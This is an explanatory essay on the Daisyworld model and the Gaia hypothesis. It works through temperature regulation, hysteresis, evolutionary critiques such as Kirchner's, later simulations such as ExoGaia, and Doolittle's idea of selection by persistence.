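| Luminosity | Black daisies | White daisies | Albedo | Temperature with daisies | Temperature when bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
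| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 0.394 | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 0.533 | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 0.620 | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

The star's output rises by half from the top row to the bottom. The bare planet warms by 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5. You can check the bottom row by hand. A planet with an albedo of 0.620 absorbs 917 × 1.2 × 0.380, or about 418 watts per square metre, and radiates that amount at 293.1 kelvin, or 20.1 °C.

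That the planet cools as its sun brightens is the oddest thing about Daisyworld. Watson and Lovelock called it "rather surprising" and proved it from their equations by calculus. It also has a simple explanation. With both colours present, black patches are always at 27.5 °C and white patches at 17.5 °C. Bare ground, by the same kind of formula, is always at 22.5 °C. The planet's temperature is the average over these patches:

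T = 22.5 − 5(W − B)

A brighter star favours white daisies, so the planet has more patches at 17.5 °C and fewer at 27.5 °C, and the average temperature falls even though no individual patch has cooled. Similarly, a country's average income can fall while everybody's income stays the same, if the country gains poorer people and loses richer ones.

At L = 1.2 the planet absorbs about 6 per cent less sunlight than at L = 0.8, because it is much more reflective.

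Sweating can reduce a rise in body temperature but cannot reverse it, because the sweat glands would slow down without some extra warmth. Likewise, in the feedback formula T = D / (1 − g) from the thermostat discussion, a negative g makes the final shift smaller than the forced one but never reverses it. White daisies, however, spread as long as they grow faster than they die, and they keep the area they have gained when growth and death balance again. Their correction therefore remains after the disturbance to local temperatures has gone. Wood and colleagues compare this with controllers that engineers build to leave no lasting error. The planet's average temperature overshoots because the mixture of patches has changed permanently. In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found the feedback formula so awkward here that they introduced their own measure of how strongly the daisies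 damp a disturbance.

Contrary to the usual summary of the model, *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* shows that the planet is therefore not exactly at the best temperature for its daisies. It is a little too warm on average under a dim star and a little too cool under a bright one. One colour of daisy is always 5 degrees above its optimum and the other 5 degrees below, so both grow at about 92 per cent of the best possible rate.

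### The limits, the collapse and the way back

The daisies can regulate the temperature by changing their mix of colours only while both colours survive. By the formulas above, the white daisies disappear when the star is dimmer than about L = 0.74, and the black ones when it is brighter than about 1.36. Saunders's solution gives limits of 0.75 and 1.38. Outside these limits, any regulation depends on a single colour.

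The last black daisies die when the star reaches L = 1.36, with the planet at 19.1 °C. White daisies then cover 67 per cent of the planet and have no rivals left to displace. As the star brightens further, they warm towards 22.5 °C, the temperature at which they grow fastest, and spread a little. They can't cover more than 70 per cent, because even at their fastest growth they need 30 per cent of the ground to be bare to replace their dead. They reach that limit at about L = 1.48, when the planet is at 24 °C.

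After that the feedback becomes positive. Each further rise in temperature takes the white daisies further past their optimum, so they grow more slowly and cover less of the planet. The planet then reflects less light and warms more, which slows their growth again. At first this feedback is weak, and the daisies settle at a slightly smaller area. By L = 1.56 they are at about 29.5 °C and still cover 64 per cent of the planet, but g in the feedback formula has reached 1, and any further warming removes more daisies than can grow back. The remaining daisies die out, and the planet warms from about 31 °C to about 62 °C with almost no further increase in the star's brightness.

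Suppose the star now dims again. While it was brightening, the planet at L = 1.5 was at 24 to 26 °C and had a thriving population. When the star dims back to L = 1.5, the planet is bare and at 59 °C. A few white daisies sown on it would be only 5 degrees cooler, and nothing can grow at 54 °C. A large population could keep the planet cool enough to live on, but a few daisies hardly change its albedo.

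A few white daisies can spread over bare ground only if their growth rate exceeds the death rate of 0.3, which requires their own temperature to be below 37.1 °C. They are 5 °C cooler than the planet as a whole, so the planet must be below 42.1 °C. A bare planet gets that cool only when the star has dimmed to about L = 1.22. The white daisies then spread, and the planet cools to about 20 °C.

This is hysteresis, meaning that the planet's state depends on its history as well as on its star's current brightness. At any luminosity between L = 1.22 and 1.56, the planet can be stable either with daisies and a comfortable temperature or hot and lifeless. Similarly, black daisies that are already growing can keep the planet warm under a star too dim for new ones to start growing.

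| Event | Luminosity | Planet just before | Planet just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star brightening: black daisies take hold | 0.72 | 3 °C | 24 °C |
| Star brightening: white daisies die out | 1.56 | 31 °C | 62 °C |
| Star dimming: white daisies return | 1.22 | 42 °C | 20 °C |
| Star dimming: black daisies die out | 0.62 | 10 °C | −7 °C |

Lenton and Lovelock put these four events at luminosities of 0.68, 1.50, 1.16 and 0.6. They used a flux about 4 per cent higher, so each event comes at a luminosity about 4 per cent lower. A shortage of seeds did not cause the failure to return. Watson and Lovelock changed the luminosity in small steps and restarted any extinct daisies at 1 per cent cover at every step, but on the hot planet the new daisies died each time.

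Lenton and Lovelock also tested the daisies against sudden catastrophes by killing half of each colour at every step in luminosity. Over most of the range, the temperature disturbance shrank to about a third of its size within two cycles of the population equations. Recovery took longer closer to the hot limit. At L = 1.35 on their scale, the cull killed the whole population, which would otherwise have survived until 1.50. The planet's temperature beforehand gave little sign of this vulnerability, since it was still within a few degrees of the optimum.

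### One colour, and a planet with clouds

Watson and Lovelock ran the model with one kind of daisy at a time, which helps show how much of the regulation comes from having two opposed colours. Daisies the same colour as the ground did not change the planet's temperature, so they survived only while the star kept it within their range. Lenton and Lovelock calculate that the two colours together survive over more than twice the range of luminosity that these neutral daisies do.

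Black daisies alone do regulate the planet's temperature. Between about L = 0.9 and L = 1.05, they keep it near 32 °C, while a bare planet would warm from about 19 to 31 °C. When the star brightens, some black daisies overheat and die, so the planet absorbs a smaller share of the sunlight. But the steady temperature is too warm for the daisies to thrive. At L = 1 they cover only about 15 per cent of the planet and are at 36.6 °C, barely half a degree below the temperature at which they could no longer replace their dead. The bare planet, at 26.9 °C, would be closer to their optimum. They also die out at about L = 1.07, whereas neutral daisies would last until 1.14.

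*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes this as control by a single rein. Wood and colleagues trace the comparison to work in physiology on how bodies regulate things such as temperature. A rein can pull but not push. Similarly, a heater can keep a room at 22.5 °C when it's colder outside, but it can't cool the room in a heatwave. Black and white daisies pull the temperature in opposite directions, so together they can resist a change in either direction.

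Watson and Lovelock then tried to break the feedback. They supposed that warm air rising over the black daisies formed white clouds, with an albedo of 0.8. The black daisies were still warmer than the white ones, but now they cooled the planet. White daisies went extinct, because both colours now made the planet colder and the warmer kind always had the advantage. The planet's temperature stayed steadier than it would have without life. If it fell, the black daisies grew more slowly and covered less ground, so less cloud formed and the planet warmed again.

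They traced this to the shape of the growth curve, which falls off on both sides of an optimum temperature. As daisies spread, they push the temperature further in one direction, until it reaches a range where more daisies mean slower growth and the spread stops. Daisies that warm the planet therefore settle at a temperature above the optimum, and daisies that cool it settle below. Watson and Lovelock concluded that the worst outcome of reversing a feedback was the loss of the less well-adapted species, and that the model was always more stable with daisies than without. Critics have since found ways to make daisies destabilise a planet by changing assumptions that this paper did not vary.

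### What the model refutes

Daisyworld was a reply to Doolittle and Dawkins. Robertson and Robinson (1998), in *Darwinian Daisyworld*, say it was meant to show that organisms can collectively regulate the global environment without conscious or altruistic behaviour. One working example, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, provided the example does not assume the thing said to be necessary.

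Daisyworld needs no foresight, because a daisy's growth depends only on the bare ground available and the current temperature where it stands. It also needs no selection among planets, because the model has only one planet, which leaves no offspring. Selection takes place among the daisies, which vary in colour, pass their colour on, and spread at different rates because of it.

The cheat argument, the strongest part of the case against Lovelock, assumed that all organisms share a benefit equally. But a white daisy under a bright star gets most of the benefit of its colour itself. In the example with the suddenly brighter star, white daisies were 10 degrees cooler than black ones and grew almost twice as fast. Their spread cooled the whole planet, including the black daisies, but this was not altruism, because sharing the benefit did not put the white daisies at a competitive disadvantage.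 By biologists' definitions, the daisy's own cooling could be an adaptation, while the planet's cooling is a by-product.

So the model refutes the claim that regulation by living things *requires* foresight, altruism or competition among planets. Dawkins had doubted that anyone could build a working model of regulation by ordinary selection within one planet, but Daisyworld is one. However, it works because a daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction, so whatever selection favours locally also helps regulate the planet's temperature. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that is not common in the real world. For example, a microbe whose waste gas warms the planet gets no extra warmth itself.

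### What its authors said about the Earth

Watson and Lovelock warned readers at the start that "we are not trying to model the Earth". They wanted a fictional world that clearly displayed the close coupling of life and environment, which they believed to be important on the real one. At the end they called extrapolation from Daisyworld to the Earth "to say the least, rather tenuous at this stage". They expected the mean temperature to be less strikingly steady on a more realistic round planet, where sunlight varies with latitude, than on their flat one.

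Weber (2001), in *On homeostasis in Daisyworld*, found that the fixed local temperatures central to the derivation follow from the model's basic assumptions and do not seem to have a parallel on the Earth. Lenton and Lovelock themselves say that Daisyworld cannot settle whether or how the Earth regulates itself. Plants do affect the climate through their colour, particularly in the northern forests, but over geological time life appears to have affected it more by changing the gases in the air.

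In 1989 Lovelock described Daisyworld as "just an invention, a demonstration model", but in the same passage he said that, once its details were filled in, it became a general theory and a theoretical basis for Gaia. The first description is easier to defend. The equations show that one kind of coupling between organisms and climate regulates a planet, but only evidence about the Earth can show whether it has that kind of coupling.

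The collapse leads Lenton and Lovelock to suggest that the Earth may be in a state like that of Daisyworld under a bright star, where living things keep the planet habitable but could not recolonise it if they vanished. Some organisms cool the Earth by speeding up the weathering of rock and helping clouds to form. Lenton and Lovelock estimate that removing them could warm the planet by 25 to 60 degrees, which would make it too hot for most organisms whose cells have nuclei. They admit that the separate effects may not simply add up, so the estimate is not a firm forecast.

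Watson and Lovelock thought the growth curve might carry over from Daisyworld to the Earth. They argued that all living things grow best at some temperature and worse on either side of it, and that life as a whole probably influences the Earth's temperature. For illustration, they supposed that life removes carbon dioxide from the air and that cold limits its activity. If the Earth cools, ice and barren ground spread, life removes less carbon dioxide, and the gas builds up and warms the planet again. They speculated that some such mechanism "may have played a part".

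The loop works much like the planet with clouds, since life cools its surroundings and the cold holds life back. No organism has to gain individually from the cooling, but the planet does have to be colder than the temperature that suits life best. If the Earth were too warm for most of its organisms, further warming would make them less active, they would remove less carbon dioxide, and the planet would warm more, as Daisyworld does when its white daisies begin to fail.

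## Whether Daisyworld's stability is built into its assumptions

Daisyworld's temperature stays stable because white daisies cool both themselves and the planet, while black daisies warm both. Watson and Lovelock chose this link between local and global effects, and could have chosen a different one. Wood and colleagues report that evolutionary biologists have often criticised the model for assuming that what benefits a daisy also benefits the planet. If that link alone produces the stability, natural selection without it might destabilise a climate as often as it stabilises one.

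Kirchner already held this view in 1991, when NZ Skeptics quoted him calling Daisyworld "an essentially arbitrary view of how the world works". He said it regulates temperature only because its daisies have contrived properties, and that it would fail with more realistic ones.

### Selection when everyone shares the effect

Kirchner set out the argument in full in 2002. Timothy Lenton, an Earth system scientist who had worked with Lovelock, and the ecologist David Wilkinson replied, and in 2003 Kirchner restated the argument because he thought they had misread it. His argument is that organisms share their environment, so a trait that improves it helps organisms with and without the trait equally. Both leave more offspring in the same proportion, so the trait does not become more common. Selection favours a trait only if it gives its carriers an advantage over other organisms, and such a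 trait may be good or bad for the planet.

Suppose a mutation lets a microbe grow 1 per cent faster and also makes it release a gas that changes the climate. As with the cheats, the gas changes every microbe's growth by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the mutants' advantage. They spread equally fast whether the gas cools an overheated planet or heats it further.

Lenton and Wilkinson took Kirchner to be raising the problem of cheats, which he denied ever having mentioned. His argument does differ from the cheat argument, which shows that selection works against help that lowers the helper's own fitness. Kirchner's argument requires no loss of fitness, so it applies even to waste products that an organism makes at no disadvantage to itself, and it predicts no trend in either direction. In his view, Daisyworld evolves stabilising feedback only because any daisy that improves the planet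 also gains an advantage over the other daisies on it.

Some real traits help both the organism that has them and its surroundings. For example, legumes enrich poor soil with nitrogen. But Kirchner points out that their root nodules keep as much of the nitrogen as possible for the plant, and the soil gets what leaks out.

Even writers sympathetic to Gaia now accept much of this. Boyle (2025), who defends a different route to planetary stability, treats it as a basic fact that local selection often favours traits that destabilise the planet's climate or chemistry.

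### Feedback on growth and feedback on selection

Kirchner's argument concerns which traits spread and leaves out changes in the number of organisms. Lenton had separated these two effects in 1998, calling them feedback on selection and feedback on growth.

In feedback on selection, a trait changes the environment, and the change affects organisms with the trait differently from organisms without it. As white daisies spread, they cool the planet, which takes away the advantage of being white. Kirchner accepts that such feedback exists. For example, as nitrogen-fixing plants become common, leaked nitrogen builds up in the soil, other plants do better, and the fixers lose their advantage. But he adds that feedback can also increase a trait's advantage. Organisms that are good at hoarding a scarce nutrient make it scarcer, which makes hoarding more advantageous, until the surroundings are badly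 depleted and the surviving organisms are all efficient hoarders.

In feedback on growth, environmental changes affect all organisms equally. No trait gains an advantage, but the whole population grows or shrinks, and so does its total effect on the environment. If a microbe's gas makes the planet too cold for microbes, there will be fewer microbes and less gas. This loop works even if every microbe is identical, so it doesn't require natural selection to favor traits for their effect on the climate.

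Lenton and Lovelock think that the weathering of rock may work this way. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, and many organisms speed it up, probably because it releases phosphorus, a nutrient they are short of. Selection did not favour faster weathering for its effect on the climate. While the Earth was warmer than the best temperature for growth, the cooling may have helped the organisms responsible. After land plants evolved, carbon dioxide and temperature fell far enough to limit growth, which in turn limited weathering. This account of Earth's history has not been demonstrated, but it does not require an organism to cool itself first.

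### Letting the daisies evolve

The original daisies could not change. Several researchers have loosened that restriction to see whether the regulation survives.

In 1989 Lovelock added cheats to Daisyworld. These were grey daisies the same colour as the ground, which grew 5 per cent faster because they made no pigment. They took over only while the star kept the planet comfortable. Once the planet overheated, the white daisies returned, because staying cool helped their growth more than making pigment slowed it. Lenton and Lovelock conclude that regulation can only emerge from traits that help their carriers more than they burden them. That is true of Daisyworld, but it also means Kirchner is right about the model, since white daisies defeat the cheats through a benefit to themselves.

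Lenton and Lovelock also started the planet with a single grey type and let its albedo mutate in steps of 0.05. A darker daisy appeared under the dim star, then a series of paler ones as the star brightened. With albedo limited to 0.75, regulation lasted until a luminosity of 1.5. When albedo could rise as high as 1, it lasted until 3.2, when a bare planet would have been at 130 °C. Chance mattered when mutations were rare. In one set of ten runs, two never established a new colour, and life died out at a luminosity of about 1.1. Selection can therefore produce regulation from a single type, but these runs still assumed that pale daisies cool themselves.

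Changing the daisies' preferred temperature did the most damage to the model's stability. The mathematician Peter Saunders noticed in 1994 that black daisies always sit at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, so selection should make each colour prefer its own temperature. Robertson and Robinson let the preferences move towards the prevailing temperature, which destroyed the regulation. They inferred a trade-off between organisms' ability to regulate their environment collectively and their ability to adapt to it.

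In the extreme case, adaptation is instant and has no drawbacks, so each colour grows at its peak rate at any temperature. A brighter star then gives white daisies no advantage, because black ones grow just as well in the heat, and the mixture of colours stays the same. If the star brightens from L = 1 to L = 1.2, the planet warms from 21.8 °C to about 35.5 °C, almost as much as bare ground would. With the original daisies, which don't adapt, it would have cooled to 20.1 °C. The adapted daisies still thrive at 35.5 °C, so losing the regulation does them no harm.

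Lenton and Lovelock replied in papers from 2000 and 2001 that no real organism can adapt to everything. Chemistry and cell structure set limits, and surviving near those limits can require energy. When they restricted how far the daisies' preferred temperature could shift, and slowed growth as the daisies neared the limits, regulation returned. To compare versions of the model, they varied the star's brightness slightly and recorded how far the temperature moved with and without life. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

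| Version of Daisyworld | Luminosities at which daisies survive | How far the temperature moves without life, compared with its movement with life |
|---|---|---|
| Daisies the colour of the ground | 0.74 to 1.11 | 1.0 times |
| Original black and white daisies | 0.68 to 1.50 | 4.9 times |
| Original daisies plus grey cheats | 0.68 to 1.50 | 6.0 times |
| Colour mutates from grey | 0.74 to 1.50 | 1.3 times |
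| Preferences adapt within limits | 0.51 to 2.32 | 1.4 times |

The reply is good as far as the survival of life goes. With limited adaptation, daisies survive over more than twice the original range of luminosity, partly because Lenton and Lovelock assumed that they can evolve to tolerate a wider range of temperatures. But the planet's temperature is much less steady than before. Unlimited adaptation removes any reason for one colour of daisy to replace the other, so the remaining regulation must come from the limits on adaptation. On this account, a planet's temperature drifts as long as its organisms can adapt to the change, and regulation begins when they no longer can.

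Lenton and Lovelock conclude from this that if the Earth regulates itself, its climate should stay within narrower bounds now than it did when there were only microbes. The reason is that structurally complex organisms, which evolved late, can adapt to a narrower range of temperatures than microbes can.

Staley (2002), in *Darwinian Selection Leads to Gaia*, made evolving preferences part of the case for Gaia, objecting to the treatment of the best conditions for life as a fixed property of organisms. If organisms inherit their preferences with some variation, selection can lead to an equilibrium that is optimal for the organisms present. That may be so, but part of the match between life and its environment then comes from life adapting to the environment. Kirchner makes this point about rainforests. Trees do make the forest damper, but one tree hardly alters the dampness, while its survival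 depends on it. Seeds of many species land in the forest and those suited to wet conditions survive, so rainforest trees would suit their climate just as well if they had no effect on it.

### How a species that spoils its own conditions steadies them

Suppose that a planet without life would sit at 20 °C. A species arrives that warms it, by up to 12 degrees when the species is flourishing. It does best at 15 °C, its numbers fall off in a straight line on either side, and it cannot live below 5 or above 25. Another species cools the planet by up to 12 degrees. It does best at 25 °C and cannot live below 15 or above 35. Neither gets any private benefit from what it does to the climate. (These figures serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.)

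If T₀ is the temperature without life, then between 15 and 25 °C the planet settles where

T = T₀ + 12 × (25 − T)/10 − 12 × (T − 15)/10

which simplifies to T = (T₀ + 48) / 3.4. With T₀ at 20 the answer is 20 °C, and each species is at half strength. If the star brightens enough to take a lifeless planet to 30 °C, the living one goes only to 22.9 °C. The warmth favours the species that cools and holds back the species that warms.

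A critic of Daisyworld would swap the preferences, so that the species that warms the planet grows best at 25 °C and the species that cools it grows best at 15 °C. The planet can still balance at 20 °C, but a slight warming now helps the warming species and harms the cooling one, so the planet warms further. This warming eventually stops, because above 25 °C the cooling species has died out and the warming species has passed its optimum, so every further degree reduces its numbers and its effect. The planet settles at 28.2 °C, where T = 20 + 12 × (35 − T)/10. A slight cooling at the start would have taken it to 11.8 °C instead, with only the cooling species left.

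The planet resists disturbance at either temperature. If the temperature it would have without life rises by 4 degrees, the warm planet heats up by only 1.8 degrees. Under the unfavourable arrangement, the planet loses one of its two species and the mild climate in which both could live, but it still regulates its temperature.

In all these stable states, each surviving species pushes the temperature away from the value at which it grows best, as Daisyworld's daisies do. This is why Watson and Lovelock could put clouds over the black daisies without losing the regulation. The benefit a daisy gets from changing its own temperature helps decide which daisies survive, but the stability comes from the growth curve.

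The comparison with reins goes back to Manfred Clynes, who applied it to physiology in 1969. According to Wood and colleagues, Saunders and later Inman Harvey, a British researcher in artificial life, argued that Daisyworld works like a pair of reins. One influence pulls the temperature up and another pulls it down, and each benefits from its own pull. Regulation needs only the opposed pulls, and one of them can come from something nonliving.

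The same reasoning supports a deeper objection of Kirchner's than his complaint that the daisies are contrived. Gaia's supporters had claimed that organisms both stabilise their environment and alter it in ways that benefit them. But an organism that improves conditions for itself multiplies and improves them further, which is positive feedback. The feedback becomes stabilising only when the organism is making conditions worse for itself. Kirchner concluded that the two claims are inconsistent.

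He is right about small changes. In the steady state, one more warming organism is bad for the others of its kind. But life as a whole may still have made conditions better than they would be on a lifeless planet. In the example, the warming species does best at 25 °C. It is at 68 per cent of full strength on the planet it has heated to 28.2 °C, and would be at 50 per cent if the planet had stayed at 20 °C. Black daisies alone under a moderate star do worse than they would at the bare planet's temperature. Whether regulation benefits the regulators therefore depends on what the temperature would have been without them.

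### A hundred species with random preferences

Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, built a model without Daisyworld's link between an organism's effect on the environment and its private benefit. The model has a single environmental variable, which could stand for temperature, and 100 kinds of organism. Each kind has a preferred value between 0 and 100, chosen at random, and its abundance falls off around that value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Each kind also raises or lowers the variable in proportion to its abundance, with the effect chosen at random. The organisms do not compete for space, which made the test harder because competition strengthens the regulation in Daisyworld.

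Dyke and Weaver started the variable at 10 and applied an outside force that grew steadily from zero. Without feedback from life, the variable would have risen faster and faster. In the simulation, it stayed near one value for a long time, then jumped and stayed near another. On each plateau, the organisms' combined push cancelled the outside force.

Two kinds of organism form a stabilising pair if one raises an environmental variable, the other lowers it, and the one that raises it prefers the lower value. For a random pair, the chance that their effects are opposite is one half, and so is the chance that their preferences are in the right order. The chance of a stabilising pair is therefore one quarter. By the same reasoning, the chance of a destabilising pair is also one quarter. Random life has no bias towards stability, as Kirchner supposed.

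With many kinds of organism, the sum of their pushes on the variable, plotted against its value, is a wavy curve that crosses zero in several places. Each crossing is a balance point. It is stable if the total push changes from raising the variable to lowering it as the variable increases, because a small rise then meets a downward push, and unstable if the change goes the other way. The two types alternate along the curve, so about half the balance points are stable. The standard formula for how often a random curve crosses zero gives about four and a half crossings for Dyke and Weaver's settings, a little over two of them stable. The variable moves away from the unstable points and settles at a stable one, so anyone who studied the planet afterwards would find stabilising feedback, although the organisms had supplied stabilising and destabilising feedback equally.

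This answers Kirchner's challenge, at least in principle. A planet can end up with stabilising feedback even if selection does not favour it, provided that at least one stable point exists and the planet can reach it without leaving the range in which organisms can live.

Adding more kinds of organism increased the expected number of stable points, but only up to a threshold. The shape of the response made no difference as long as its width was limited, so skewed and double-peaked curves worked as well as bell curves. As environmental variables were added, the number of stable points grew exponentially, but the chance that a planet would stay within bounds on its way to one fell roughly linearly. A real biosphere must cope with temperature, acidity, oxygen and salt at once. Dyke and Weaver wondered whether a planet that acquired its variables one at a time, starting from a stable state, would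 do better, but they did not test this.

A disturbed planet did not always return to its old state. In a version with four variables, the system had settled by time 20, and a sudden shock at time 50 moved it to a different stable point. A jump caused by a gradual force reverses only after the force falls well below the level at which the jump happened, much as Daisyworld's star must dim a long way before the daisies come back.

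Dyke and Weaver also built in some assumptions. Some organisms thrive at every environmental value between 0 and 100, and they respond to a change much faster than the environment moves. Slower organisms could weaken the regulation considerably. The organisms also cannot evolve, a restriction that Robertson and Robinson had found very important. However, Dyke and Weaver report that an earlier, very similar model let both preferences and effects mutate without much change in the result.

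### Microbes that share one atmosphere

Hywel Williams and Lenton had meanwhile approached the problem by simulating evolving microbes. In their Flask model, first published in 2007, each flask contains a community of microbes, and nutrients flow in and out. The incoming liquid has a constant temperature, and each microbe raises or lowers the temperature of the flask by a set amount as a by-product of feeding. All the microbes in a flask share the same temperature. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, report that temperature regulation still emerges robustly, including when the microbes have more complicated diets.

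Nicholson and colleagues adapted the model to whole planets and called the result ExoGaia. Its microbes eat one gas and excrete another, and each gas either traps heat or reflects starlight. A planet's temperature settles where

(1 − I) × T = (1 − R) × 500

Here I is the fraction of the planet's heat that the atmosphere retains, R is the fraction of starlight it reflects, and 500 is the energy arriving from the star. The units are deliberately unrealistic. All microbes grow best at T = 1,000, which a planet reaches if its atmosphere reflects nothing and retains half the planet's heat. Gases stay in the air far longer than a microbe lives, so a microbe's effect on the climate gives it no advantage over its neighbours.

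Nicholson and colleagues simulated planets that each had eight possible gases and a random network of geological reactions that turn one gas into another. They generated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity, the chance that a reaction links any two gases, and ran each planet 100 times, for 90,000 runs. In each run they added one species of microbe when the planet first reached the microbes' preferred temperature, or after a long wait if it never did. They then followed the run for 500,000 steps while the microbes' descendants mutated to eat and excrete different gases. Without microbes, more than 70 per cent of the planets would have become too hot for life.

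| Connectivity | Planets where life failed in all 100 runs | Planets where life lasted in all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 77 |

Across all nine levels, life lasted to the end of every run on 305 of the 900 planets, about a third. It never became established on 237, and results were mixed on the other 358.

The regulation works through feedback on growth, and life pushes the temperature in only one direction. On the planets that can support life, microbes cool the surface by eating gases that trap heat, while geology warms it by replacing them. If the planet is slightly too cold for the microbes and warms a little, they multiply, eat more of the gases and cool it again. If it is already too hot, further warming kills microbes, the gases build up, and life usually dies out. The only stable temperature is therefore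 below the one that suits the microbes best, as in the version of Daisyworld where clouds form over the black daisies.

Geology largely determined which planets could keep this up. Successful planets had many loops of reactions that turned waste back into food, so microbes with only a few diets could influence most of the atmosphere. Where the reaction network had gaps, microbes had to fill them, and a fluctuation in temperature then disrupted the food supply as well as the climate. On a few planets, life caused its own failure when it consumed a thin layer of warming gas, chilled the planet and starved before geology could warm it again.

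Nicholson and colleagues warn that their numbers do not carry over to real planets, so the figure of a third should not be read as a forecast. They chose a set of gases that warms the planet on average, so that many planets would reach a habitable temperature, though they found the same behaviour with other sets. They also kept the star's output constant, so most of the runs test whether life can stop its planet from overheating as the atmosphere fills, not whether it can cope with a sun that brightens by a third over billions of years.

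### What regulation needs, and where it settles

Daisyworld's stability does not depend on Watson and Lovelock's link between private and public benefit, but it does require organisms to tolerate only a limited range of temperatures. If they could adapt without limit, as Robertson and Robinson allowed, nothing would hold the temperature at any particular level. Limited tolerance is an assumption about biology, but a much safer one than the daisies' convenient colours, since every known organism has upper and lower temperature limits.

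Life's effect must also be large. If the two species in the example could each change the temperature by at most 1 degree instead of 12, a forcing of 4 degrees would change the planet's temperature by 3.3 degrees rather than 1.2. Models of this kind cannot show whether organisms on the Earth act strongly and quickly enough on a given variable, so that has to be measured.

Lenton has argued that feedbacks through life "automatically tend to stabilise habitable conditions", because organisms can act on a planet only while they can live there. Kirchner agrees that this holds at the edges of habitability, and calls it close to a proof by definition, but he thinks it is a poor sort of regulation. He compares it to a drunk driver whose truck bounces between the parked cars on either side of the street, which could be said to regulate its path. Plankton multiply until they have stripped the ocean's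 surface of nutrients, and then starvation stops them. This keeps their numbers steady but leaves much of the sea close to a desert.

The comparison is fair to some of the models and too harsh on others. The two opposed species in the example hold the planet midway between their preferences, well inside the limits of both. A single species counteracting geology or a star settles on the wrong side of its optimum, at a distance that depends on how much it has to counteract. None of the models holds the planet at the best value for life, and in most of them different organisms would have held it at a different value.

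A self-regulating planet may be habitable only for the organisms that regulate it. Kirchner notes that the conditions in which at least some organisms can live span more than 60 °C and a hundredfold range of oxygen levels. A species can therefore push a planet to a state that it tolerates and most others do not, and feedback will then keep the planet there. Dyke and Weaver's jumps between plateaus carry a similar risk, because a planet that loses one stable state may pass through conditions that kill much of its life before it reaches another. Some of Gaia's defenders now see such repeated resets as a kind of selection.

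## The proposal that feedbacks are selected because they persist

Ford Doolittle made the first evolutionary case against Gaia in 1981, and since 2014 he has been trying to answer it. He still thinks that a planet without offspring fails the usual conditions for natural selection. But he now finds those conditions too narrow, because things can differ in how long they last as well as in how many copies they leave. If selection can favour things that last longer, it might favour feedbacks that keep a planet fit for life, even though the planet never reproduces.

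### Survival without offspring

Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, was already making a similar argument about Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 40 hectares and grows from a single root system. Because Pando has survived for tens of thousands of years, Bouchard thinks it must be "doing something right without reproduction", as Doolittle reports in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019). New trunks come up within 40 metres of old ones, and those in poor soil die sooner, so the grove gradually becomes better suited to its ground. A sceptic can count each trunk as an offspring and explain all this by ordinary natural selection. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur accepts that Pando alone is not a reason to abandon the standard theory.

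Suppose that 1,000 planets start with life and that none of them spreads it to another planet. In each period, life has a 10 per cent chance of dying out on each of 500 hardy planets and a 50 per cent chance on each of the other 500, which are fragile.

| Periods elapsed | Hardy planets with life | Fragile planets with life | Hardy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 450 | 250 | 64% |
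| 3 | 365 | 63 | 85% |
| 5 | 295 | 16 | 95% |

Persistence selection sorts things that don't reproduce according to how long they last. It has made hardy planets nearly universal among the survivors without producing any new ones. Arthur compares it to a sieve.

Doolittle's 2014 model extended the sieve by letting things change while they last. Suppose all 1,000 planets start out fragile. In each period, one in ten of the fragile planets whose life survives acquires, by accident, a feedback that makes it hardy. After five periods, 82 planets still have life, and 64 of them, more than three quarters, have the feedback. If the feedback had made no difference to survival, 41 per cent of the survivors would have had it.

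A planet that acquires one such feedback also has more time to acquire another. With these numbers, a fragile planet has one chance in eleven of acquiring a feedback before its life dies out. If further feedbacks arise at the same rate, a hardy planet has nearly one chance in two of acquiring the next. Improvements can therefore build on one another, which Dawkins thought impossible without offspring. But the process is wasteful, because by the fifth period 918 of the 1,000 planets are lifeless and nothing replaces them. Each planet must also acquire every improvement itself, whereas a bacterium with a useful mutation can have millions of descendants, any of which may acquire the next one.

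### When there is only one planet

Now suppose there is a single planet, equally likely to have started hardy or fragile, and it still has life after five periods. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability that it is hardy is 95 per cent, but the number now describes what someone should believe about the planet. There is no population whose make-up could have changed, and the planet is as hardy as it was at the start.

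If planets can acquire feedbacks, the lone survivor may really have changed, and the chance that it has the feedback is more than three-quarters. Doolittle thinks this is enough, arguing that a surviving lineage is likely to carry traits that helped it survive, whether or not there were ever others.

In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, the philosophers of biology Hermida and Okasha (2025) accept this reasoning for a population of planets but reject it for a single planet. In a population, a feedback becomes more common because of what it does, which justifies calling it an adaptation. On a single planet, the feedback arose by accident and life then persisted, which is not enough to make it an adaptation.

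Timothy Lenton, who has defended Gaia for longer than Doolittle has, raises a related difficulty. In the example, a planet has a one in ten chance of acquiring a feedback whether or not the feedback is useful. Lenton (2025) points out in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that survival determines which planets we can observe, but does not explain any tendency to acquire the right properties. He wants a mechanism that works within a single planet.

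### Rival clades

Doolittle looked for the missing population on the Earth itself. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Everything now alive belongs to the clade of a single ancestral cell or species, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). Other cells or species presumably lived alongside LUCA, and some of them must have founded clades that later died out. The living part of Gaia is then the clade that outlasted its rivals, and Doolittle concluded that he and Dawkins had been wrong to demand a universe full of planets.

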